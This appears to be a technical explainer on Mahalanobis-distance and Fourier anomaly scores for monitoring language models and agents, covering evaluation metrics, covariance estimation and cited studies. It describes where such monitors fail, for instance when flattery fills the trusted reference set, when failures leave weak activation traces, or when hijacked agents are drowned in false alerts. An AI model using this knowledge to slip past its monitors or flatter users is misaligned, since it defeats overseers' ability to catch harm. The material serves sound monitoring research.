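# Mahalanobis-distance and Fourier anomaly detection for monitoring AI systems: assumptions and failure modes

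## Monitoring an AI system with anomaly scores

Anomaly detection is the statistical task of finding cases that do not resemble the rest of the data. Card companies use it to spot stolen cards, and factories use it to spot failing machines. To monitor an AI system this way, an operator records numbers while the system runs, learns their usual pattern from a period of trusted operation, and flags inputs or outputs whose numbers depart from that pattern. The operator needs no examples of failures in advance, which matters because nobody can list every way a model might go wrong.

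Two methods from classical statistics can be used to monitor an AI system with little computation. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a list of numbers lies from normal data, allowing for the spread and correlation of those numbers. A Fourier score measures how the fluctuations of a sequence are distributed over slow and fast oscillations. Both produce an *anomaly score*, a number meant to be larger the less a case resembles normal data. Both also depend on assumptions about normal data, and the formulas still produce plausible-looking scores when those assumptions are false.

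### From one response to an alert

An airline might use a language model to handle bookings. When a customer asks to move a flight, the model looks up the reservation with a software tool and writes a reply. While computing the reply, the model produces many internal values, called *activations*. The monitor copies some of them into a list of numbers that represents the response, called its *feature vector*. It then computes an anomaly score by comparing this vector with a *reference set* of vectors from earlier responses that the airline trusts. If the score exceeds a threshold, the response goes to a person for review.

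Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a monitor of nearly this design on simulated airline and retail customer service. The monitored system was an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools. At each step, just before the agent acted, they recorded the activations at the last token (word or word fragment) of the prompt. Depending on the model, this gives a vector of 3,584 to 8,192 numbers. The reference set held only successful runs, as judged by the final state of the customer database. For each number, they calculated the average and typical spread over those runs. A new step's score is its distance from the averages in units of that spread, and a run's score is that of its most unusual step. This score does not account for correlations between the numbers, so it is a simplified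 relative of the Mahalanobis distance, but the other stages would be the same with the full version.

Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold to flag 10% of trusted runs, so one good run in ten triggers an alert. A bad run can still score below the threshold. They recommend using the score to decide which runs a person reviews first, because most alerts are false when failures are rare.

The response to an alert varies. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) considers the signals a model learns from, where the supervisor can investigate a suspicious case or discard it. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (Tonini, Vandin and colleagues, 2024) describes work with the maker of a tissue-paper machine, who cared only about disturbances lasting minutes. Flagging one second of such a disturbance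 was enough, because it would bring an expert to investigate.

### One vector per case

Feature vectors can come from activations, text embeddings, or simple statistics of the output, such as its length and the time it took to generate. A text *embedding* is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Each response yields one vector, so the Mahalanobis distance suits this data.

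Suppose four trusted responses have lengths of 80, 80, 120 and 120 tokens. Their *mean*, the sum divided by the count, is 100 tokens. Their *variance*, the average squared deviation from the mean, is 400, and their *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance, is 20 tokens. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. If the short responses took 4 seconds each and the long ones 6, each length is 20 tokens from its mean and each time is 1 second from its mean in the same direction, so the covariance is 20 × 1 = 20.

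If a response of 120 tokens arrives after 4 seconds, the length and time are each normal but their combination is unusual, so a monitor that checked them separately would miss it. The Mahalanobis distance uses the *covariance matrix*, which contains all variances and pairwise covariances, to give more weight to deviations in directions where normal data vary little.

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed the idea while working with measurements of the human body, which pose the same difficulty because one dimension tends to grow with another. He began analysing such measurements of people in Calcutta in the 1920s and set out the distance in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the activations of neural networks that classify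 images. The method computes a mean for each class of image and one covariance matrix for all classes, then scores a new image by its distance from the nearest class mean. The aim was to recognise *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the reference set, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a network trained to recognise animals and vehicles.

How surprising a given distance is depends on the shape of the distribution. The usual assumption is a *Gaussian* distribution, or bell curve, in which values cluster around the mean and extremes become rare very quickly. If response lengths were Gaussian with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 20, about 95% would lie between 60 and 140 tokens, and roughly one in 3.5 million would exceed 200.

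A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian does. Suppose a thousand requests take 1 second each and one takes 1,000 seconds. The slow request raises the standard deviation from zero to about 32 seconds, so a 30-second delay, thirty times the usual, lies within one standard deviation of the mean. In the worst cases the variance is infinite, and its estimate never settles however much data the operator collects. Tonini and colleagues found non-Gaussian data even in fault-free operation of the paper machine. They plotted five of its 119 variables, and the curves were far from bell-shaped.

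### An ordered sequence

A Fourier score measures patterns in the order of a sequence's values. Shuffling the values destroys these patterns but leaves the mean and variance unchanged. A language model gives each successive token of a text a probability, and the logarithms of these probabilities form one such sequence, called a *log-probability sequence*. Other examples are a quantity measured at each layer of the network and hourly readings of a service's latency (the delay before it answers) or of the share of requests it refuses.

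*Frequency* is the number of cycles per step. If latency peaks every afternoon, an hourly record of it completes one cycle every 24 steps, so its frequency is 1/24. A model stuck repeating an eight-token phrase may produce a cycle every eight tokens, a frequency of 1/8. The *discrete Fourier transform* (DFT) rewrites a finite sequence as a sum of oscillations at different frequencies. The *periodogram* estimates the power at each frequency from the squared size of its oscillation.

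In *SpecDetect*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) to tell human writing from machine writing. They subtracted the mean from a text's log-probability sequence, took the DFT and added up the squared magnitudes of its coefficients. Human texts tended to have higher totals because their word choices swing more widely between the expected and the surprising.

Last month's periodogram is a guide to this month's only if the process is *stationary*, meaning that its mean and variance stay constant and the correlation between two values depends only on the gap between them. A refusal rate that fluctuates around 2% in the same way all year is stationary. If the rate rises from 2% to 6% after a policy change, the process is not stationary, even though there may be nothing wrong with the model.

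The physicist Arthur Schuster introduced the periodogram in 1898 because he was dissatisfied with claims that the weather followed a 26-day cycle. He complained that nobody had asked whether such cycles might be accidents. *On the Investigation of Hidden Periodicities* works out how large an oscillation chance alone would produce. One twice the expected size turns up about once in 23 trials. Schuster named the periodogram by analogy with the spectrum of light, in which tides would give a sharp line at the lunar month and sunspots a broad band near eleven years. He also pointed out that his probabilities assume successive values are independent, which they seldom are, since a high barometer today makes a high one tomorrow more likely. The same objection applies to successive tokens of a text.

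Computing a DFT directly takes about N² operations for a sequence of N values. Cooley and Tukey's *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series* (1965) describes a method, now called the *fast Fourier transform* (FFT), that takes fewer than 2N log₂ N operations when N is a power of two. For 1,024 values, that is fewer than 20,480 operations instead of about a million. Both figures are negligible compared with the computation needed to run a language model.

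### Why a good score can make a poor alarm

Researchers usually judge an anomaly score by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal cases flagged as the threshold moves. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. For example, if three normal responses score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

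An AUROC below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal runs. When Naagarajan and Streif used transcript length as the anomaly score, the AUROC was 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, and 0.456 on retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. Their activation score did better in both domains and reached 0.787 overall.

AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the field for paying so little attention to that choice. Two other measures are calculated at a single threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that the monitor flags. *FPR@95* is the share of anomalies that the monitor accepts as normal when its threshold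 accepts 95% of normal cases. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which is easy to misread because "positive" here means "normal". The false positives are therefore missed anomalies, and the false-alarm rate at that threshold is 5%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a high FPR@95. In one test by Lee and colleagues, which used images of house numbers as the anomalies, the basic Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.939 but an FPR@95 of about 45%, so nearly half of the house-number images passed as normal. Refinements to the method cut the FPR@95 to under 4%, while the AUROC rose only to 0.991.

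The other difficulty is that anomalies are rare, which AUROC does not take into account. It compares anomalies with normal cases one pair at a time, so it is the same whether anomalies are half of all traffic or one case in a million. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect of rarity on detectors of agents that an attacker hijacks by planting instructions in the material they read. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions contained an attack, only 7.6% of its alerts were true, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Unlike the methods described above, this detector was trained on labelled attacks, but rarity lowers the share of true alerts in the same way for any detector.

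When attacks are rare, false alerts can outnumber true ones even if the detector catches most attacks. If 20 of 1,000 sessions contain an attack, a detector that catches 80% of attacks and has a 20% false-alarm rate raises 16 true alerts and 196 false ones. To raise more true alerts than false ones while still catching 16 attacks, it would need a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%. The share of alerts that are true also depends on the normal traffic. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the proportion of harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks, that share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

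An alarm can also be correct but come too late for an operator to intervene. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports a test on the language model Apertus, using a score computed from log-probabilities in a moving window. The score separated failed responses from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.996, and at a strict threshold it caught 97% of the failures, but it almost never raised the alarm before the failure. It is therefore good enough for auditing finished responses but of little use for interrupting the model before it fails.

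### Unusual and harmful behaviour

An anomaly is only a statistical difference from the reference set, and many differences are harmless. If the airline's trusted responses are all in English, the first customer who writes in Finnish will probably trigger an alert.

Johnston and colleagues found this confusion in an existing benchmark. Its models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob, and the detector has to notice the faulty reasoning. Since every normal prompt contained the same name, a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. They therefore spread the two roles over 32 names and tested on names that were not in the reference set. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations of Mistral 7B, detection was then worse or no better on every task except modular addition, so some of the earlier success had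 probably come from the names.

Harmful behaviour can also look normal. If a model flatters its users in every trusted response in the reference set, the detector learns to expect flattery. Harm may also leave little trace in the recorded numbers. Johnston and colleagues treat the idea that anomalous behaviour produces outliers inside the network as a testable hypothesis.

Naagarajan and Streif's study of customer-service agents shows that failures can leave only a weak trace in the activations. Most failing agents stopped before the task was done and wrote a polite, fluent message handing the customer to a human, but some successful runs ended the same way. When they kept only the failures in which no tool had returned an error, leaving 73 failures to compare with 62 successes, the AUROC of the activation score fell to 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). This is only slightly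 better than chance, and operators have the fewest other ways of noticing these failures.

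## How the Mahalanobis distance scores an output

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a feature vector x is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of normal data and Σ is its covariance matrix. The vector x is a column of p numbers, one for each feature, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. Detectors usually take d² itself as the anomaly score, because the square root would leave the ranking of responses unchanged.

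With a single feature, Σ is the variance σ², and the formula becomes (x − μ)²/σ². If the mean is 100 tokens and the standard deviation is 20, as in the earlier example, a response of 140 tokens has a d² of 4. With several features, the calculation still starts by subtracting the mean from x. It then multiplies this deviation by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, which replaces division by the variance and also accounts for correlations. Finally, it multiplies each entry of the result by the matching entry of the deviation and adds the products to get d².

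Suppose the two features are the length of a response and the time it took, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Σ then has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and its inverse has about 5.26 on the diagonal and −4.74 off it. A response that is two standard deviations longer and two standard deviations slower than average has the deviation (2, 2). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives about (1.05, 1.05), so d² is 2 × 1.05 + 2 × 1.05, or about 4.2. A response that is just as long but two standard deviations faster than average has the deviation (2, −2). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives (20, −20), so d² is 80.

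Both responses are about 2.8 units from the mean in Euclidean (straight-line) distance. If the features are Gaussian, 99% of normal responses have a d² below 9.21. A threshold at that value accepts the long, slow response and flags the long, fast one.

### Why a small deviation can dominate

The eigendirections of Σ are p perpendicular directions along which normal data are uncorrelated. Each has a single variance, its eigenvalue λᵢ. If yᵢ is the component of the deviation x − μ along the i-th eigendirection, then

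d² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + yₚ²/λₚ.

This follows from writing Σ as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigendirections and Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The inverse is then UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ, and multiplying the deviation by Uᵀ gives the components yᵢ. Each term of the sum is the squared number of standard deviations between x and the mean along one eigendirection.

In the example, one eigendirection is the diagonal along which length and time rise together, with variance 1.9. The other is the diagonal along which length rises as time falls, with variance 0.1. Each response lies on a different diagonal, at a squared distance of 8 from the mean. Dividing 8 by the variance along each diagonal gives 4.2 for the response on the first and 80 for the response on the second.

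A much smaller departure along the low-variance diagonal triggers an alert. A response at (0.7, −0.7) is well within the normal range on each feature, yet its d² is 9.8, above the threshold. A response at (2.9, 2.9) is extreme on both features but has a d² of only 8.9. Whether this sensitivity to direction helps depends on where the anomalies are. The sensitivity also makes the score fragile, because a small error in estimating a small eigenvalue can change d² a lot. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, as it would be if length and time were perfectly correlated, Σ has no inverse and d² can't be computed with the formula.

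### From distance to probability

The density of a Gaussian distribution in p dimensions is

f(x) = (2π)^(−p/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−d²/2),

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Taking logarithms gives

log f(x) = −d²/2 − ½ log|Σ| − (p/2) log 2π.

Only the first term depends on x, so sorting responses from the smallest d² to the largest sorts them from the most probable region of a Gaussian to the least probable. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that many other anomaly detectors also score cases by an increasing function of an estimated density, such as its logarithm.

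The eigendirection form also shows how large d² should be for normal data. If x is Gaussian, the p components yᵢ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance λᵢ, so each yᵢ/√λᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. The distance d² is the sum of the squares of these p scaled components, so by definition it follows a *chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom*, which has mean p and variance 2p. With two features, the probability that a normal case exceeds a value t is exp(−t/2), which equals 1% at t = 9.21. About 12% of normal responses would score above 4.2, and about four in a billion billion above 80.

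An operator can therefore choose a false-alarm rate and look up the threshold. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that play Atari games. They grouped game states by the action the agent chose, fitted a Gaussian to the activations for each action, and flagged a state if its distance to the nearest group exceeded the chi-square threshold. Strictly, the chi-square result applies to the distance from a state to its own group. The nearest group may be closer, so if the groups are Gaussian, the threshold would flag at most the intended share of normal states. The result also assumes that μ and Σ are known exactly, but in practice they are estimated.

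The threshold rises with the number of features. With 1,000 features, d² averages 1,000 for normal data, has a standard deviation of about 45, and exceeds 1,107 in 1% of cases. A fault that shifts the activations by five standard deviations along one eigendirection adds 25 to d² on average. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 98% of such faults when there are two features, but about 4% when there are 1,000, because the increase is smaller than the ordinary variation in the sum of the other 999 terms.

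### When thresholding the distance is the best test

Suppose we know the density f₀ of normal data and the density f₁ of anomalies. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the one that catches the most anomalies flags x when the ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) exceeds a threshold.

If f₁ is constant, the ratio is largest where f₀ is smallest, so the best test flags the regions where normal data are rarest. For Gaussian data, those are the regions where d² is largest. Thresholding the Mahalanobis distance is therefore optimal when normal data are Gaussian and anomalies are equally likely everywhere in some large box around the normal data. The box is necessary because a constant density can exist only over a bounded region.

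*Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) proves in general that if anomalies have constant density, flagging low-density points is the most powerful test, even when the share of anomalies in the test data is unknown. The region the test accepts is a *minimum-volume set*, the smallest region that contains, say, 99% of normal data. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) builds a detector on the same theorem. For Gaussian data, the minimum-volume set is an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions) stretched along the high-variance directions.

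Real anomalies need not follow a constant density, which is assumed because their distribution is unknown. If the fault described above always shifted the activations along the same known direction, a test of that direction alone would catch 99.6% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while d² would catch 4%. Anomalies can also gather near the mean. If a fault made a model's activations collapse to their average values, d² would be zero, its lowest possible value, whereas 99% of normal cases with 1,000 Gaussian features score between about 890 and 1,120. A second threshold for unusually low scores would catch this fault, but an operator would have to think of adding it.

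No single test is best against every kind of anomaly. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) makes this point about searches for new physics in particle data, where the form of the signal is unknown. Its method is optimal for rejecting the hypothesis that the data are all background, but probably not for detecting any specific new particle.

Many classic detectors implicitly assume that anomalies are uniformly distributed, according to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020). Its experiments suggest that the intuition behind this assumption does not carry over to deep image anomaly detectors when the anomalies are natural photographs. A photograph of the wrong object shares most of its structure with the normal photographs.

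### One Gaussian or several

The formula needs a mean and a covariance matrix, but normal data often form several clusters. An airline's trusted responses, for example, might form one cluster about flight changes and another about refunds. Three variants of the score treat such clusters differently.

The *class-conditional* distance is the one that Lee and colleagues applied to image classifiers. If μₖ is the mean of class k and Σ is the shared covariance matrix of deviations from the class means, the score is

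d²_class(x) = minₖ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ).

The Mahalanobis distance score assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance matrix, so their points form clouds of the same shape and orientation around different centres.

Lee and colleagues based this assumption on the *softmax*, the last step of a neural classifier. It computes a score wₖᵀx + bₖ for each class from the activations x and converts the scores into probabilities. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix, the probability of each class given x has exactly this form. The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for every class and cancels, which leaves a linear function with wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ. They concluded that the activations of a trained classifier "might" be Gaussian with a shared covariance, but non-Gaussian activations can lead to the same softmax. Lee and colleagues also assigned images to the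 class with the nearest mean and found about the same accuracy as with the softmax. This shows that the class means are informative, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the distributions. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that several strong image models violate both the Gaussian and the shared-covariance assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues estimated a separate covariance matrix for each action instead of a shared one. The term ½ log|Σₖ| in the log-density then differs between groups, so the group with the smallest distance may not have the highest density.

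The *marginal* distance, which Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, proposed for neural classifiers, fits one Gaussian to all the normal data:

d²₀(x) = (x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀).

Here μ₀ is the overall mean, and Σ₀ includes variation both between and within classes. This distance needs no labels, which is convenient for a language model whose responses are not sorted into classes. It assumes that the whole reference set follows a single Gaussian distribution.

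The *relative* distance subtracts the marginal distance from the class-conditional one. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, defined it as

d²_rel(x) = minₖ [(x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)] − d²₀(x).

This score is a likelihood ratio by the log-density formula, apart from a factor and a constant. It compares how well x fits the best class with how well it fits a single Gaussian for all normal data. The score relies on the class-conditional assumptions and also needs the single Gaussian to describe reasonably well what the classes have in common. The score can be negative.

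To see how the three differ, suppose half the airline's responses are refunds, with a mean of (−3, 0) on two features, and half are flight changes, with a mean of (3, 0). Within each kind, both features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The overall mean is then (0, 0), and the overall variances are 10 and 1.

| Response | Class-conditional | Marginal | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a typical change of flight | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
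| (0, 0), midway between the two kinds | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (6, 0), beyond the changes of flight | 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| (3, 5), extreme on the second feature | 25 | 25.9 | −0.9 |

The marginal distance gives its lowest score to the midpoint, where there are few normal responses. The relative distance handles the midpoint well but gives the last response the same score as a typical one. The second feature has the same mean and variance in both kinds of response, so it contributes equally to both distances and the subtraction removes it. The relative score is meant to cancel such features, but this also prevents it from detecting an anomaly confined to them.

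### The near-OOD problem

Researchers call an anomaly *near-OOD* if it closely resembles normal data in content and *far-OOD* if it does not. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs that show 10 and 100 kinds of object, respectively. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 are near-OOD. Images of house numbers are far-OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

Ren and colleagues found that the class-conditional distance often misses near-OOD cases, and they used the eigendirections to explain why. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalous data, the anomalous images had clearly larger distances only in the 120 directions with the highest variance. In the remaining directions, the two sets had similar distances on average. Those directions still contributed a large part of d², which obscured the difference, and the AUROC was only 0.75.

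They reproduced the problem in a simulation with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. On one feature, the two normal classes had means of −1 and +1, and the anomalies had means of −3 and +3. The other 1,023 features had the same distribution for normal and anomalous cases. A typical anomaly was therefore eight standard deviations from the nearest class on the one feature that differed, which adds 64 to d². The shared features add about 1,023 to d² in every case, with a standard deviation of about 45. The class-conditional distance had an AUROC of 0.83. Subtracting the marginal distance cancelled the contribution of the shared features and raised the AUROC to 1.

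On real data the gain was smaller and depended on the network. Some of the networks tested were *pre-trained*, or first trained on a large general dataset. Some were then *fine-tuned*, or trained further to classify the task's normal data. The table gives AUROCs from Ren and colleagues for three tasks: CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, DNA fragments from ten known classes of bacteria against fragments from 60 unknown ones, and requests within a virtual assistant's scope against requests outside it. ViT is an image model. BERT is a text model, but the DNA tests used a version pre-trained on DNA.

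| Task | Network | Class-conditional | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Photographs | ViT, pre-trained | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Photographs | ViT, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| DNA | trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| DNA | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 |
| Assistant requests | BERT, pre-trained | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| Assistant requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |

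Fine-tuning removed the advantage of the relative score for photographs and assistant requests, though not for DNA. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning deletes most of the features that do not help distinguish classes, leaving little for the relative score to cancel. This evidence suggests that an operator would benefit more from the relative score when monitoring a general-purpose model without fine-tuning it, provided the reference set has meaningful classes.

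The class-conditional distance can also become a worse detector as the model gets better at its task. On the DNA task, its AUROC reached 0.662 early in training, then fell to 0.531 as the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

Near-OOD cases remain difficult. In tests with a small image network, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.69 for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.80 after adjusting the covariance matrix.

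### Why the distance works at all

Lee and colleagues presented the class-conditional distance as a measure of how confidently a classifier can place an input in one of its classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted this explanation because it seemed implausible that all classes would share one covariance matrix. A softmax classifier separates classes largely by the angle of their activations, so the classes tend to spread outwards from a common centre, each with its own orientation. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore asked why the score still detected anomalies so well.

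Their main test compared the class-conditional distance with the marginal distance, which leaves out the classes. If the score worked by measuring confidence in a class, the marginal distance should do much worse. They tested both on *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier, using two network designs, three datasets and four attack methods. In 23 of the 24 combinations, the two AUROCs were within 0.03 of each other. The exception was one attack on a network trained on CIFAR-100, where the class-conditional score had an AUROC of 0.853 and the marginal score 0.735.

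They then tested which eigendirections mattered, using a network trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as anomalies. The nine directions with the highest variance held about 70% of the variance and were enough to classify the images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512. The other 503 gave 20.5% accuracy, not far above the 10% expected by chance. But these low-variance directions, which the classifier had little use for, were more useful for detecting anomalies. A class-conditional distance using only these 503 directions had an AUROC of 0.941, slightly above the 0.939 of the full distance, while the top nine alone reached 0.881.

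This also explains why the distance combined well with ODIN, a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence. Combining two measures of that confidence would have helped less. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers as anomalies, the marginal distance alone reached an AUROC of 0.977, ODIN alone 0.955, and the combination 0.994.

The adversarial tests and the comparison with ODIN combined scores from several layers of the network, using weights set with labelled anomalies, so an operator without such examples should not expect AUROCs as high. When the anomalies at test time differed from those used to set the weights, the two distances could perform very differently. The class-conditional score had an AUROC of 0.434 in one such case, compared with 0.767 for the marginal score, but led by 0.979 to 0.788 in another.

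The finding also does not extend to near-OOD cases. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.529 for the marginal distance, barely above chance. The useful signal was in the high-variance directions, and using only the top 76 raised the AUROC to 0.797. House numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in texture and layout, which a classifier can mostly ignore, whereas a photograph of an unfamiliar animal differs mainly in the features that distinguish one animal from another. Which directions matter also depends on the network. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* that low-variance directions dominated detection in some image models but not in others.

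Later work has not settled how much the classes matter. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a training penalty that pulls each class into a tighter cluster. Classification accuracy rose, but the average AUROC of a Mahalanobis-distance detector fell slightly, from 0.948 to 0.937, which fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's view. Podolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, give another explanation for text. They argue that fine-tuning makes a model represent all in-domain requests similarly, so other requests stand apart. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found evidence that class information helps. Normal images tend to lie close to one class mean and far from the others, while anomalies show a weaker contrast. Adding a measure of this contrast to the distance improved detection on all three of their image benchmarks.

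## Estimating the mean and covariance of normal behaviour

An operator never knows μ and Σ, and has to estimate them from a reference set of n cases. The usual estimates are the average of the reference vectors, x̄, and the *sample covariance matrix*

S = [(x₁ − x̄)(x₁ − x̄)ᵀ + … + (xₙ − x̄)(xₙ − x̄)ᵀ] / (n − 1).

The detector then computes d² with x̄ and S in place of μ and Σ. This substitution makes almost no difference with two features and thousands of cases, but with thousands of features, as in activation vectors, the errors in S can make most normal cases look anomalous.

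### Why the sample covariance fails

The n reference vectors lie in a flat space of at most n − 1 dimensions, just as two points lie on a line and three on a plane. They do not vary in directions perpendicular to that space, so S has a zero eigenvalue for each independent perpendicular direction. If n is at most p, there is at least one such direction and S has no inverse. The shortest activation vectors in Naagarajan and Streif's study had 3,584 numbers, so an operator would need at least 3,585 trusted cases to compute the full d².

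With more cases, S usually has an inverse, but its eigenvalues are still wrong. The smallest eigenvalue of S is the lowest variance of the reference cases along any direction. By chance, the sample's variance is below the true variance in some directions, so the smallest eigenvalues come out too small. The largest come out too large because the sample's variance is above the true variance in other directions.

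Ledoit and Péché (2009), in *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles*, call this excess spread the main problem with the sample covariance matrix. When every true eigenvalue is 1, the Marčenko–Pastur law, a 1967 result about large random matrices, puts the eigenvalues of S between about (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))². With 100 features and 200 cases, they run from 0.09 to 2.9. Since d² divides by the eigenvalues, a deviation along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue counts almost 12 times as much as it should. A deviation along the direction with the largest counts about a third as much as it should, but this reduction is far too small to offset the inflation.

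### How anomalous a normal case looks

For Gaussian data, the average effect on a new normal case x has an exact formula. The estimated mean has an error of its own, so x − x̄ has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ instead of Σ. The inverse of S is too large by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − p − 2) on average. Because x is independent of the reference set, the two factors multiply:

E[d²] = p × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1)/(n − p − 2) = p(n² − 1) / (n(n − p − 2)).

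Suppose the operator estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of p Gaussian features from n reference cases. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of a new case from the same distribution is then finite only if n is greater than p + 2. With 100 features and 200 reference cases, it is about 204. If the operator knew μ and Σ, the average would be 100 and the 99% threshold would be about 136.

*Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, 2026) uses the full distribution of this distance, which is that of p(n² − 1)/(n(n − p)) times an F-distributed variable with p and n − p degrees of freedom. An F distribution describes the ratio of two independent chi-square variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. The table uses this distance distribution for 100 Gaussian features.

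| Reference cases | Average d² of a new normal case | Share of normal cases above 136 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 204 | 97% |
| 500 | 126 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 111 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1.3% |

A common rule of thumb is to use more than five cases per feature. At five per feature, an operator who takes the threshold from the chi-square distribution still gets a false-alarm rate of 29% instead of the intended 1%.

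Checking the detector on its own reference set will not reveal the problem. The average d² of the reference cases is always p(n − 1)/n, whatever their distribution (99.5 in the first row of the table), so the detector looks well calibrated on the data used to compute S even though it flags nearly every new case.

An operator can correct the false-alarm rate by taking the threshold from the F distribution, which gives about 320 in the first row, or by setting it on trusted cases not used in the estimation. The detector will still be less sensitive than one with the true μ and Σ. If a fault shifts the features by five standard deviations along one direction, a detector with the true values would catch about 26% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. With 200 reference cases and the corrected threshold, it would catch about 11%.

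### What each remedy costs

Collecting more trusted cases improves S itself, but ten cases per feature would require about 36,000 for a vector of 3,584 activations, and someone has to vouch for all of them. Near-duplicates, such as successive steps of one conversation, add less information than independent cases. Small reference sets hurt detection in practice. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested a language-model detector of requests outside a system's scope. After training on five examples of each kind of request, the detector performed poorly with a covariance matrix computed from 60 examples.

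*Dimension reduction* keeps only the k eigendirections with the highest variance, so the reference set has to be large relative to k rather than p. *ReMaD* (2026) argues for this with large pre-trained models because they have many features that a particular task hardly uses, and the full distance magnifies the noise in those features.

The discarded directions may contain the anomaly. In the earlier example of response length and time, the direction in which both rise together holds 95% of the variance. A detector that kept only this direction would give the long, fast response at (2, −2) a d² of 0 instead of 80. On real data, the low-variance directions were more useful for Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers but not for Ren and colleagues' near-OOD photographs, so an operator cannot know in advance whether discarding them will help.

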